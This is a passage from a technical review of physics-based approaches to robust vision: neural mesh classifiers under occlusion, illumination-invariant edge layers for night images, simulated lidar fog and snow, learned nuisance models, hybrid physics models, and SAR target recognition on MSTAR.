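A rigid box cannot represent the difference between a hatchback and a limousine. Wang, Ma and colleagues therefore start with a sphere of 2,562 vertices and train a small network $\Psi$ to move them into the shape of an object:

$$v'=s\,\big(v+\Psi(v,z)\big)$$

The code $z$ selects a shape and $s$ sets the scale. The network learns from the computer models in PASCAL3D+, which has four to ten per category. For a new picture, the program adjusts the pose, shape and scale together.

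Using an adjustable shape instead of a fixed average one raised pose accuracy within 10 degrees from 56.5% to 60.5% on three categories. The adjustable shape also helped outline the whole object, including the hidden part. With 60–80% of the object hidden, the predicted and true outlines overlapped by 57.5%, compared with 47.6% for an earlier generative method.

As a classifier, however, the deformable model was less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 except under the heaviest occlusion. It was 94.1% accurate on unoccluded pictures and 67.8% with 40–60% of the object hidden, compared with 98.7% and 74.1% for the ResNet. Under the heaviest occlusion the two were about level, at 43.2% and 42.6%. The adjustable shape may be part of the problem, because a mesh that can change shape may also fit objects of the wrong class better, as with the free haze term in the two-pixel example. This is a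 guess, since Wang, Ma and colleagues tested the effect of a fixed shape only on pose and outlines. Their result does show that render-and-compare with learned features is not enough to make a classifier robust.

### Classification without rendering

Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *NOVUM*, kept most of RCNet's training and removed the rendering from classification. NOVUM represents each class by about 1,100 small three-dimensional Gaussians (soft blobs) on the surface of a box, each with a feature vector $C_k$. As in NeMo, pose labels determine which training features belong to which blob. To classify a picture, the program ignores where the blobs are. It scores each class by

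$$S_y=\sum_i\max\Big\{\max_{k\in y}f_i\cdot C_k,\ \max_n f_i\cdot\beta_n\Big\}$$

so each location contributes its best match with any part of the class or with any of 2,560 background features $\beta_n$. A picture with a car's wheels above its roof would get the same score as a normal one if the local features stayed the same. The program uses the positions only afterwards, if someone also wants the pose.

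| Classifier | Nothing hidden | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | OOD-CV | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 93.8% | 77.8% | 45.2% | 51.4% | 78.7% |
| Swin-T | 99.4% | 93.6% | 77.5% | 46.2% | 64.2% | 78.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 99.4% | 95.3% | 81.3% | 50.9% | 56.0% | 85.6% |
| ViT | 99.3% | 94.7% | 80.3% | 49.4% | 59.0% | 87.6% |
| RCNet | 99.1% | 96.1% | 86.8% | 59.1% | 86.0% | 90.2% |
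| NOVUM | 99.5% | 97.2% | 88.3% | 59.2% | 85.2% | 91.3% |

Both methods are much more accurate than the baselines when a large part of the object is hidden. RCNet has the lowest accuracy on unoccluded pictures, so higher in-distribution accuracy cannot explain its lead under occlusion.

NOVUM is about as accurate as RCNet, although it does not check whether the parts are in the right places. Rendering and searching for a pose therefore seem to add little or nothing to classification accuracy on these tests, but they require much more computation. NOVUM's matching takes about 0.01 seconds per picture on one graphics card, whereas RCNet takes 0.8 seconds on eight older ones.

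Pham, Schiele and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Plato's Cave*, describe NOVUM's rule as "bag-of-words" matching, after text classifiers that count words and ignore their order. To make the decisions easier to interpret, they replaced each class's features with a small set of cluster averages, and they report that the result remained robust. They also found that NOVUM's two highest class probabilities are extremely close together even when its answer is right, which makes the probabilities a poor guide to which answers to trust. The gap was about 70 times larger in their own model.

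### Which component does the work

NeMo and NOVUM were both tested with parts removed or replaced. The NeMo figures are percentages of poses estimated to within 30 degrees, and the NOVUM figures are classification accuracies.

| Change | Nothing hidden | 60–80% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| NeMo: detailed meshes replaced by one box per category | 84.1 → 86.1 | 41.3 → 46.8 |
| NeMo: no occluder or background term | 86.7 → 85.2 | 47.1 → 44.4 |
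| NeMo: standard ImageNet features | 86.7 → 69.7 | 47.1 → 26.9 |
| NOVUM: box replaced by a sphere | 99.5 → 99.3 | 59.2 → 59.0 |
| NOVUM: no background features | 99.5 → 99.3 | 59.2 → 53.0 |
| NOVUM: one feature vector per class | 99.5 → 93.2 | 59.2 → 44.0 |

The robustness of these systems does not come from exact geometry. In NeMo, boxes did better than detailed meshes, although Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille suspect that simplifying the detailed meshes removed important parts of the objects. In NOVUM, even a sphere did as well as a box.

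The occluder term made a surprisingly small difference in NeMo, 2.7 points under the heaviest occlusion. Background features mattered more in NOVUM, where they account for 6 points of its 14-point advantage over the ResNet at the same level of occlusion. The learned features had the largest effect, but the NeMo experiment overstates the value of contrastive learning because the standard ImageNet features used for comparison had no training on this task.

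Reducing each class to one feature vector lowered NOVUM's accuracy under heavy occlusion by 15 points, to about the level of the ResNet. Jesslen and colleagues conclude that geometry is important during training. The experiment shows that a class needs many local features, but one could also learn a thousand features per class without a three-dimensional model, by clustering or by their position in the image. Without a comparison to features learned this way, it is unclear how much of NOVUM's robustness comes from projection and how much from matching parts separately.

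The RCNet manuscript describes training an ordinary classification layer on RCNet's frozen features, which could have separated the effect of the features from that of the decision rule. However, it reports only how often class and pose were both right, with the pose within 10 degrees. On occluded pictures, the ordinary layer reached 15.9% and RCNet 26.6%. Much of that difference may come from pose, so it provides little evidence about classification.

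The results on side views of cars are good evidence for using physics in the decision rule for pose estimation. For classification, the evidence instead favours using geometry to guide the learning of features and leaving it out of the finished classifier.

### Categories, labels and baselines

Most of these results concern 10 or 12 categories of rigid object. NeMo was better than StarMap on 14 of 18 categories from a larger dataset, ObjectNet3D. It estimated orientation to within 30 degrees for 71.7% of wheelchairs, compared with 17.7% for StarMap, but NeMo did so for only 3.7% of pens and 6.1% of slippers. Animals would be harder still, because a dog can sit, run or curl up, and a single box has no variables for these changes in shape.

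Pose labels take a long time to produce. Zhao and colleagues needed about 15 minutes per picture to annotate OOD-CV-v2, or around 2,000 hours for 7,983 pictures. Labelling the 11,045 training pictures of PASCAL3D+ at that rate would take about 2,800 hours. Giving the baselines the same labels is a fair way to test the architecture, but someone building an ordinary classifier could use those hours to label many more pictures by class alone. To remove the need for pose labels, *DINeMo* (2025) presents neural mesh models that learn without three-dimensional annotations. *Unified Category-Level Object Detection and Pose Estimation from RGB Images* (2025) extends neural meshes to finding objects and estimating their pose and size with one system.

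Search time also limits these models. NeMo takes about 8 seconds per picture for a single known category, and the deformable model takes about 12. Fitting a separate mesh for each of the thousand ImageNet classes would multiply these times, which is another reason to prefer NOVUM's matching for classification.

A larger uncertainty is that the RCNet and NOVUM comparisons include no large network trained without labels, such as DINOv2, although the surveys of trained classifiers showed how much pretraining can matter. A more informative test would compare NOVUM's feature matching with an ordinary classification layer on the same large pretrained network. If NOVUM's lead shrank to a few points, pretraining would be an easier way to get most of the benefit.

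Adam Kortylewski and Alan Yuille co-wrote the papers on NeMo, the deformable meshes, RCNet, NOVUM and the OOD-CV benchmarks. The results are therefore not independent of one another, and the same group chose the test pictures, the baselines and how to train them. Replication by other groups would be especially useful for the classification results on OOD-CV, where the size of the lead depends heavily on how well the ResNet is trained.

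## Physics in the input layer and in the training data

NOVUM used geometry to organise its training and matched RCNet's accuracy without rendering at test time. An ordinary discriminative network might likewise get most of the benefit of physics from a better input or a better training set. Lighting and weather are natural places to try this, because fairly simple equations describe how they change a signal and because the neural mesh models rely on learned features to handle them.

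### Dividing out the light

Lengyel and colleagues built their input layer on the ratio $E_x/E$, which stays the same when the light dims evenly. If the lamp's colour is the same everywhere, the Kubelka-Munk equation for a matt surface becomes

$$E(\lambda,x)=i(x)\,e(\lambda)\,R_\infty(\lambda,x)$$

where $i(x)$ is the brightness of the light at image location $x$. Where $i$ hardly changes, the ratio equals $R_x/R$ (dropping the $\infty$).

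Suppose a wall that reflects 80% of the light meets a door that reflects 40%. By day, at a brightness of 100, the signal drops by 40, from 80 to 40. Dividing that drop by the average signal of 60 gives 0.67. At night, at a brightness of 5, the signal drops by 2, from 4 to 2, and dividing by the average of 3 again gives 0.67. An edge detector without the division would give 40 by day and 2 at night.

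The edge measure $W$ combines such ratios for the signal and for its first and second derivatives with respect to wavelength, in both image directions $u$:

$$W=\sqrt{\sum_{u\in\{x,y\}}\frac{E_u^2+E_{\lambda u}^2+E_{\lambda\lambda u}^2}{E^2}}$$

A camera records three colours and not a spectrum, so Lengyel and colleagues estimate $E$, $E_\lambda$ and $E_{\lambda\lambda}$ as fixed weighted sums of red, green and blue. They compute the gradients with a filter of width $\sigma$. The first layer of the network then outputs

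$$\frac{\log(W^2+\epsilon)-\mu}{s}$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation over the picture and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. An otherwise standard ResNet-18 receives this single edge map in place of the colour picture.

Training adjusts only one number in the layer, $\sigma$, which sets the width of the filter. A wider filter averages out more noise but loses detail. Noise matters more in the dark because the layer divides by a smaller value. If each pixel in the wall example has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio has an error of about 0.01 by day and 0.24 at night. Lengyel and colleagues compared the learned $\sigma$ with a range of fixed values, and the learned one performed best on both daytime and night pictures.

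### Day and night

They first tested the layer on rendered pictures, where they could change only the light. The training pictures showed ten classes of object under a neutral lamp, and the test pictures varied the lamp's brightness and colour. The ordinary network quickly lost accuracy as the light departed from the training conditions, while the network with $W$ was the most accurate overall. A physically based renderer follows much the same equations as the layer, so this result mainly confirms that the algebra still works inside a network.

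The test on real photographs uses CODaN, the day and night dataset on which the ordinary network's accuracy fell from about 80% to 48%. For each of its ten classes, CODaN has 1,000 daytime training pictures, 300 daytime test pictures and 300 night test pictures. Lengyel and colleagues tested $W$ and four other edge measures, and averaged the figures over three training runs.

| First layer | What the measure cancels, in theory | Day | Night |
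|---|---|---|---|
| None (colour picture) | Nothing | 80.4% | 48.3% |
| Plain edges | Nothing | 79.8% | 50.0% |
| $W$ | Brightness of the light | 81.5% | 59.7% |
| $C$ | Brightness, shadows and shading | 78.0% | 53.4% |
| $N$ | Brightness, shadows and shading, colour of the light | 77.4% | 52.0% |
| $H$ | Brightness, shadows and shading, shiny reflections | 75.2% | 50.5% |

$W$ adds 11.4 points at night and only 1.1 by day, so higher in-distribution accuracy explains little of the gain.

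The plain-edge layer doesn't divide by the signal, but its output goes through the same logarithm and normalisation. If a whole picture dims evenly, the logarithm of the squared edge strength falls by the same amount everywhere, and subtracting $\mu$ cancels the change, apart from noise and the effect of $\epsilon$. The layer therefore already copes with even dimming, yet it gains less than two points. $W$ also cancels differences in brightness within a picture, such as those between a pool of lamplight and the dark street around it, and this probably contributes most to its gain. Normalising the colours of each picture as a whole, without any edge measure, left night accuracy at about 42%.

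CODaN draws on three older datasets, one of which, ExDark, consists of low-light pictures. The day and night pictures may therefore differ in how people chose them as well as in lighting, and no reflection model would correct for the difference in selection.

### Why the more invariant measures do worse

$C$ is built from the ratio $E_\lambda/E$. In the matt equation this equals $e_\lambda/e+R_\lambda/R$, so the brightness $i(x)$ cancels even where it changes sharply, and $C$ does not detect the edges of shadows. But white, grey and black surfaces reflect all wavelengths equally, so $R_\lambda=0$ for all of them, and $C$ also misses the outline of a white van on a grey road.

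Lengyel and colleagues observed this loss in the edge maps, where $C$, $N$ and $H$ miss edges between weakly coloured surfaces. They also seem to amplify noise in dark parts of a picture. $H$ lowers performance by five points even by day, when there is no shift for the invariance to correct. Cancelling a nuisance can also cancel some of the difference between the classes, as with the free haze term in the two-pixel example.

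$W$ also discards information, since it turns a colour picture into a map of edge strengths. Giving the network both the edge map and the original colours reduced its performance. The network may have gone back to relying on colours that change at night, although Lengyel and colleagues do not establish the cause.

### How much of the gain needs physics

All the networks in the table also trained on pictures with randomly altered brightness, contrast, hue and saturation. This crude substitute for a lighting model accounts for a large part of the ordinary network's accuracy at night:

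| Night accuracy | Without colour augmentation | With colour augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 36.0% | 48.3% |
| Network with $W$ | 53.6% | 59.7% |

$W$ adds 17.6 points to a network trained without augmentation and 11.4 to one trained with it. Testing $W$ only without augmentation would have overstated the benefit of the physics by about six points, which random colour changes can supply.

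Another alternative is to change the statistics that the network uses to normalise its internal signals. Batch normalisation, a standard component of networks such as ResNet, subtracts a mean from each signal and divides by a standard deviation, both normally taken from the training set. Suppose a signal has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 by day, and darkness multiplies it by 0.3. A daytime value of 12 is normalised to +1. At night the same value becomes 3.6, which the daytime statistics convert to −3.2. Using the night-time mean of 3 and standard deviation of 0.6 brings the result back to +1.

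AdaBN, a method that makes this substitution, uses neither labels nor equations. Lengyel and colleagues re-estimated the statistics from each batch of test pictures and reached 55.6% at night, a gain nearly two-thirds as large as the gain from $W$. But the batch must be large and contain a balanced mix of classes. If a camera records only buses for an hour, AdaBN will remove what the buses have in common, just as it would remove a change in the light.

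The size of this benefit is uncertain. In *Similarity Min-Max* (2023), a later comparison on the same night pictures, AdaBN gained less than one point:

| Method, all with ResNet-18 | Night accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 53.3% |
| AdaBN | 54.3% |
| Best of six methods that brighten the picture first | 58.7% |
| $W$ layer | 60.3% |
| Training on adversarially darkened pictures | 65.9% |

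The difference may come from the implementation, since Lengyel and colleagues used a modified AdaBN. The comparison also includes a stronger ordinary network, which reduces the advantage of $W$ from 11.4 to 7.0 points. The best result comes from changing the training images, with no invariant in the input layer.

*Self-Aligned Concave Curve* (2022) reports that the layer failed on dark face detection, scoring 4.4 against 41.3 for a method that brightens the pictures and 44.4 for one that adapts the detector. On CODaN, the layer scored higher than every earlier method in the same paper's comparison. The low face detection score may be due to noise in very dark pictures, which the layer's division amplifies, but the detector may also have worked poorly with an edge map in place of colours.

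These classification results all come from a small network trained on 10,000 pictures, and *IA-CLAHE* (2026), a paper on contrast enhancement, still uses the same setup. It is therefore unclear whether $W$ would help a large pretrained network that has already learned from many night photographs. The nearest evidence comes from other tasks, where Lengyel and colleagues put the layer in front of a ResNet-101. In one, they trained the network on daytime pictures to label every pixel of a street scene, then measured the average overlap between predicted and true regions. $W$ raised this overlap from 34.1% to 41.6% on one set of night pictures and from 30.6% to 34.5% on another, while AdaBN reached 36.3% and 31.3%. The best method that also trained on night pictures reached 49.4% and 42.5%, so real night data helped more than the invariant.

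A learned form of division has a similar effect. *Image Segmentation via Divisive Normalization* (2024) describes networks with layers that divide each internal signal by the activity around it. In networks trained on real daytime street pictures, these layers raised the overlap from 0.24 to 0.29 on real night pictures and from 0.75 to 0.77 on daytime ones. Less realistic training pictures that included some night scenes were more useful at night than the real daytime pictures. Networks trained on such pictures from CARLA, a driving simulator, reached 0.31 on the same night pictures even without the extra layers, but only 0.50 by day.

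### Simulated fog and snow

A simulation can be much more exact for lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, converted scans from clear weather into foggy ones. If an object at distance $R_0$ returns the signal $P_{\text{clear}}(R)$ in clear air, the signal in fog is

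$$P_{\text{fog}}(R)=e^{-2\alpha R_0}P_{\text{clear}}(R)+P_{\text{soft}}(R)$$

where $\alpha$ describes the density of the fog and $P_{\text{soft}}$ is the light that the droplets scatter back. With $\alpha=0.06$, which corresponds to a visibility of about 50 metres, a car 30 metres away returns $e^{-3.6}$, or 2.7%, of its normal signal.

For each point in a scan, the program compares the peaks of the two terms. If the car's peak is higher, the point stays in place but becomes weaker. If the fog's peak is higher, the program moves the point to the distance at which the fog reflected the pulse. This produces false points mainly in directions without a solid object nearby, as Hahner and colleagues also saw in real fog.

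They trained five detectors on 3,469 real clear-weather scenes with simulated fog of random density added, and tested them on 786 scenes recorded in real dense fog. For comparison, they used an older simulation that models the scattered light more crudely. The scores are average precision for cars, on a scale from 0 to 100, and are higher when a detector finds more cars and raises fewer false alarms.

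| Detector | Clear weather, no simulation | Dense fog, no simulation | Dense fog, older simulation | Dense fog, physical simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.1 | 46.0 | 46.6 | 47.4 |
| PointRCNN | 76.5 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 48.0 |
| SECOND | 75.2 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 44.0 |
| Part-A² | 73.8 | 38.2 | 41.6 | 42.8 |
| PointPillars | 74.6 | 35.2 | 38.2 | 39.1 |

The physical simulation improved every detector, by 2.8 points on average. The older simulation added 1.9 points, so the more accurate physics contributed less than one additional point. Fog lowered the detectors' scores by 34 points on average, and training on simulated fog recovered about 8% of that loss. Much of the rest may be impossible to recover with any training method, because a pulse that never returns carries no information about the car.

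For pedestrians, three detectors improved and two got worse. In light fog, the average gain for cars was only 0.4 points. The dense-fog set contains just 28 cyclists, too few to conclude anything about them.

The fog model assumes that visibility determines how much light the droplets scatter back. However, two fogs with the same visibility can contain droplets of different sizes, and size affects the scattering. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculates the scattering from droplet sizes instead. It reports that car detection accuracy falls by about 10% in strong simulated fog, and that the simpler approximation overestimates how well the detector works there. The two methods gave comparable results in moderate fog. A developer who tests a lidar system only in simulated fog could therefore overestimate how well it works in the densest fog.

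Snow needs a different model, because flakes are large enough to block part of a beam. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022) describes a simulation of falling snow and a film of water on the road. The water reflects much of the laser light away from the sensor, and the simulation calculates how much from the standard laws of refraction and reflection. Applying the simulation to one-tenth of the training scans raised PV-RCNN's score in real heavy snow from 39.7 to 41.8, averaged over three training runs. (These scores use a stricter rule for matching cars, so they are not comparable with those for fog.) The average gain over seven detectors was 1.2 points, about a fifth of the difference between scores in clear weather and heavy snow.

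### Learning the nuisance from pictures

No comparably exact equation exists for turning a photograph of a street sign into the same photograph in a blizzard. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, therefore learned the change from data. They trained an image-translation network $G(x,\delta)$ on unlabelled pictures with and without the nuisance. It takes a picture $x$ and a short list of numbers $\delta$ and returns the same scene under other conditions. The classifier then learns to handle the worst of these conditions:

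$$\min_w\ \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(G(x_j,\delta),y_j;w\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss and $w$ are the classifier's weights. The formula resembles that of adversarial training, but the search is over snow or brightness instead of small changes to pixels.

$G$ is a forward model but not a physical one. It requires images of the nuisance, so it lacks the main advantage of an equation, the ability to describe conditions nobody has photographed.

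Robey and colleagues approximate the inner maximum in two ways. One method tries several random values of $\delta$ and keeps the one with the highest loss, and the other uses gradient ascent on the loss. A third method skips the search and trains on all the random variants. The random methods usually did better than the gradient method, whereas gradient methods work best in adversarial training.

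In one experiment, $G$ was learned from pictures of traffic signs at severities 0 and 2 of a nuisance, on a scale up to 5, and the classifier was trained on labelled pictures at severity 0 only. The ordinary network in the table had an advantage because it was trained on labelled pictures at both severities.

| Nuisance | Ordinary, severity 3 | With learned model, severity 3 | Ordinary, severity 5 | With learned model, severity 5 |
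|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 86.5% | 88.0% | 60.9% | 70.7% |
| Haze | 55.2% | 83.9% | 47.5% | 70.1% |
| Loss of colour | 87.9% | 90.5% | 78.8% | 89.4% |
| Rain | 72.7% | 80.7% | 66.9% | 74.8% |

The learned model helped at severities well beyond those it was trained on. It usually helped more as the nuisance became stronger, except for haze and rain. The large gain on haze at severity 3 depends on which baseline is used, since an adversarially trained network reached 83.8% at that severity, almost the same as the new method. At severity 5, that network reached only 53.4%.

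Robey and colleagues used real variation in brightness, sorting photographs of house numbers, then training on the dark ones and testing on the bright ones. Their method raised accuracy from 30.5% to 70.9%, compared with 60.1% for a standard method of adapting to unlabelled data. Both methods also had unlabelled bright photographs to learn from.

In a similar experiment with contrast, Robey and colleagues saved $G$ at eight points in its training and used each version to train a classifier. The earliest version produced random noise and gave no benefit, and the classifiers' accuracy rose as $G$ improved.

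Their comparison on ImageNet-C, the benchmark of artificial corruptions, is less convincing. The learned model beat AugMix on snow, contrast, brightness and frost, and lost to it on fog. But AugMix scored only 0.6% to 1.1% on snow, contrast and brightness, when guessing among the 50 classes would give 2%. Scores below chance probably have a technical cause, particularly since AugMix improved accuracy in other groups' tests. An ordinary network is a safer comparison, and the learned model beat it by 9 to 26 points.

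### Hybrid models and settings outside the data

Another approach combines an equation with a learned part that corrects it. *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation* (Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues, 2022) showed that such hybrids often become inaccurate under conditions where the equation is still accurate. The hybrids in the paper predict motion and don't classify anything, but the reason they fail applies to perception too.

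The systems have the form

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=F_e(y;z_e)+F_a(y;z_a)$$

For a pendulum, $F_e$ is the equation without friction, and its parameter $z_e$ is the natural frequency. The learned part $F_a$ adds the friction, whose strength is $z_a$. A separate encoder network estimates both parameters from a short recording.

The equation is valid at any frequency, but the encoder is an ordinary network trained only on a limited range. Suppose that range ends at 2 radians per second and a new pendulum swings at 3. If the encoder outputs 2, the equation will predict the motion of a slower pendulum. About one second after release from a small angle to the right, the real pendulum has reached the far left, while the predicted one is only halfway from the centre to the far left.

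Wehenkel and colleagues used the equation to generate the missing training data. They trained the hybrid as usual and froze $F_a$. Then they drew values of $z_e$ from a wider range and trained the encoder further on data simulated from those values. On three simulated systems (a pendulum, an electrical circuit and a chemical reaction that spreads by diffusion), this reduced the error outside the training range by up to a factor of about 100.

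Another test used 21 videos of a real double pendulum, which slows down as it loses energy. The training data came from the last 16 seconds of each video and the test data from the first 12, when the pendulum moved faster. The encoder estimated the initial speeds of the two arms from a tenth of a second of motion, and the system then predicted the arms' positions over 0.2 seconds. With simulated speeds added to its training, one hybrid outperformed the friction-free equation alone, a purely learned model and the same hybrid without the added speeds. Its speed estimates also had up to half the error, but it was slightly less accurate on the training data.

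Render-and-compare avoids this weakness by searching for the nuisance variables instead of predicting them with a network. A network trained on simulated radar images or gravitational waveforms has the same weakness as the encoder, because it can be relied on only within the range of the simulation.

### Shifts nobody simulated

The snow experiments in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation* also directly test whether simulating one kind of weather protects against another. They include detectors trained on simulated fog, apparently generated with Hahner and colleagues' program. With fog training, PV-RCNN's score in real heavy snow fell from 39.7 to 38.2, and the average across all seven detectors fell by 0.3 points, so training on fog did not help in heavy snow.

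Simulating the right kind of weather is not enough either. An earlier snow simulation, LISA, lowered the average score in heavy snow by 0.5 points, whereas the newer one raised it by 1.2. *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* attributes the poor transfer from fog to the difference between the physical models of fog and snow, and the LISA result suggests that differences between two models of the same weather can matter as much.

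Learned models transfer further, but in the experiments of Robey and colleagues $G$ was always trained on the type of nuisance being tested. For example, they learned a model of snow from ImageNet pictures and used it to train a traffic-sign classifier. Accuracy on snowy signs rose from 52.0% to 62.2%, about half the gain from a snow model learned from traffic signs, which raised accuracy to 74.5%.

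They also chained two models to prepare for nuisances that occur together. On ImageNet pictures with both low contrast and fog, accuracy rose from 8.4% to 23.2%, although the classifier had never seen the combination. This is useful because combined shifts, such as unusual poses in unusual surroundings, can be especially damaging, but someone still has to know which two nuisances to combine.

With hybrid models, the nearest equivalent is a change in the part that the equation leaves out. In the pendulum test, Wehenkel and colleagues raised friction from at most 0.3 in training to between 0.3 and 0.6, while also changing the frequency. The extra training on simulated frequencies still helped, but the advantage no longer held when the change in the learned part became dominant.

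A new hospital is a harder case, because nobody can list in advance everything that will differ. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), extends the method to such problems by learning how images change between the sites in the training set, in the hope that a new site will differ in similar ways. Robey reports state-of-the-art results in medical imaging. For the microscope slides from WILDS, he chose among the trained models using an out-of-distribution validation set. The benchmark's rules allow this, but it gives the method some information about conditions outside the training hospitals, which a system trained before its first deployment would not have.

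## Radar and sonar target recognition

Physical modelling suits radar and sonar better than it suits microscope slides from a new hospital, because the equations for how metal reflects radio waves and how sound travels through water are well known, and labelled recordings are scarce. Gerg and Monga (2020) point out in *Structural Prior Driven Regularized Deep Learning for Sonar Image Classification* that collecting sonar images takes support ships, crews and divers, and that classifiers often raise many false alarms in environments absent from their training data. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* that radar researchers started with physical models, moved to learned features and now often combine the two.

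Most of this research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR). An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it moves, and a computer combines the echoes into one image, as if a much larger antenna had recorded them. SAR works at night and through cloud, so lighting and cloud cover, two common nuisance variables for cameras, hardly matter, but viewing angle matters much more.

### Why a radar image changes with viewing angle

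Echoes are waves, so echoes from two parts of a vehicle can reinforce or cancel each other. Suppose the wavelength is 3 cm and two small reflectors are 20 cm apart, side by side as seen from the radar and too close together for it to separate. If the vehicle turns by an angle $\delta$, one reflector moves closer and the other further away, and the difference between their two-way paths changes by $2\times 20\sin\delta$ cm. At 2.1 degrees this is 1.5 cm, or half a wavelength, so echoes that reinforced each other now cancel and a bright spot turns dark, while a photograph of the same vehicle would hardly change.

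Flat and straight parts are even more sensitive to viewing angle. An edge 2 m long reflects radar like a narrow mirror, and its echo falls to zero when the vehicle turns 0.4 degrees away from the perpendicular. Some parts also hide others. *Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (Yin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how parts of an aircraft that face away from the radar often fade or vanish from the image.

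The depression angle, at which the radar looks down on the scene, also affects the image. A vehicle 2 m tall casts a radar shadow about 7.5 m long at a depression angle of 15 degrees and 2 m long at 45 degrees. Different surfaces also face the antenna when the view is steeper.

### Templates, geometry and networks

The oldest approach stores images of each vehicle as templates and picks the class of the most similar one. The images change quickly with viewing angle, so the library has to be large. Covering ten vehicles at every degree of the compass from six depression angles takes 21,600 images, and covering changes such as a turned gun turret, an open door or a missing fuel tank takes more.

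Another approach predicts the image from the vehicle's geometry. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux et al., 2026) describes Salsa, a simulator that follows radar rays as they bounce around a three-dimensional model of the vehicle and calculates the reflected field where each ray leaves the last surface. Researchers can compare such predictions with a measured image, which puts the physics in the decision rule, or train a network on them.

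The third approach trains a network that learns features from labelled measured images. These images must cover the same angles and configurations as the template library, unless the network can generalise between them.

### The attributed scattering centre model

At radar frequencies most of a vehicle's echo comes from a limited number of bright points and lines, such as corners and edges, called scattering centres. In the attributed scattering centre model, the echo at frequency $f$ and aspect angle $\varphi$ is the sum of their contributions. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a survey, give it as

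$$E(f,\varphi)=\sum_i A_i\left(\frac{jf}{f_c}\right)^{\alpha_i}e^{-j\frac{4\pi f}{c}(x_i\cos\varphi+y_i\sin\varphi)}\,\mathrm{sinc}\!\left(\frac{2\pi f}{c}L_i\sin(\varphi-\bar\varphi_i)\right)e^{-2\pi f\gamma_i\sin\varphi}$$

where $j$ is the imaginary unit, $f_c$ is the radar's centre frequency, $c$ is the speed of light and $\mathrm{sinc}(u)=\sin(u)/u$. Each scattering centre has seven parameters:

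| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $A_i$ | Strength of the echo |
| $x_i,\ y_i$ | Position |
| $\alpha_i$ | Change of strength with frequency, which depends on shape: 1 for a corner between flat plates, 0.5 for a cylinder, 0 for a sphere |
| $L_i$ | Length, which is 0 for a point-like centre |
| $\bar\varphi_i$ | Direction that a long centre faces |
| $\gamma_i$ | Change of strength with angle for a point-like centre |

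The exponential containing the position produces the interference between the two reflectors, and the sinc term produces the narrow flash from the long edge. Together, $\alpha_i$ and $L_i$ identify the type of reflector. For example, $\alpha_i=1$ indicates a three-sided corner if $L_i=0$ and a two-sided corner if $L_i>0$.

$\alpha_i$ is hard to measure. A radar needs a bandwidth of about 0.5 GHz to resolve details of 0.3 m. At a centre frequency of 10 GHz, an echo with $\alpha_i=1$ is only about 5% stronger at one end of that band than at the other, so noise can easily hide the difference.

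A program finds the parameters by minimising the squared difference between the signal the formula predicts and the measured signal. A common method, orthogonal matching pursuit, adds one scattering centre at a time, choosing the one that best matches the remaining signal. Some classifiers then pair the centres with those of stored templates and pick the class whose template fits best.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Physics Inspired Hybrid Attention for SAR Target Recognition*, instead feed the scattering centres into a network. They group centres with similar parameters, using four groups in their main experiments, and turn each group back into an image showing only that part of the target. The network divides its internal features into the same number of groups, multiplies each group by a map computed from one of these images, and learns how much weight to give each feature. It adds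 the result to the output of an ordinary attention module, which weights the features without physical information, so a poor fit of the scattering centres should do limited harm.

This puts physics in the input representation. The formula is the same for every vehicle and has no variable for depression angle, so it describes the echo in one image but cannot predict how the same tank would look from a steeper angle. Predicting that requires a model of the tank. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) use one in *Multi-Level Heterogeneous Knowledge Transfer Network on Forward Scattering Center Model*. They compute scattering centres in three dimensions by tracing rays through a geometric model, then transfer what a network learns from these centres to a network for measured images.

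### MSTAR and its test conditions

Nearly all the comparisons use MSTAR, a set of radar images of military vehicles that US defence agencies released in the late 1990s. Each image shows one vehicle and is 128 by 128 pixels, with a resolution of about 0.3 m. The usual version has ten classes of vehicle, seen from almost every compass direction. In the standard operating condition, a classifier trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and is tested on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees. Deep networks now reach about 99% accuracy, but the two angles are so close that this is mostly in-distribution accuracy.

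Extended operating conditions change something more substantial:

| Change | Typical test |
|---|---|
| Depression angle | Three of the classes at 30 or 45 degrees |
| Configuration | Other individual vehicles of the same type, with different equipment |
| Occlusion | 10% to 50% of the target hidden artificially |
| Noise or resolution | Added Gaussian noise, or coarser images |

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the extended tests, so results from different papers often can't be compared. Developers also know the test images in advance and can adjust their methods to them.

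### Networks with and without scattering features

Huang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by training each network once, on images at 17 degrees, and testing it on three sets. The first contained the same vehicles at 15 degrees, the second added four unseen variants of two vehicles, and the third contained three classes at 15, 30 and 45 degrees. They trained on different shares of the 2,747 available images (10% is about 27 images per class) and averaged five runs. Each cell gives accuracy without and then with the scattering features.

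| Network and share of images | Same vehicles | With unseen variants | Changed depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, 90% | 95.4 → 97.4 | 91.7 → 94.4 | 60.4 → 62.1 |
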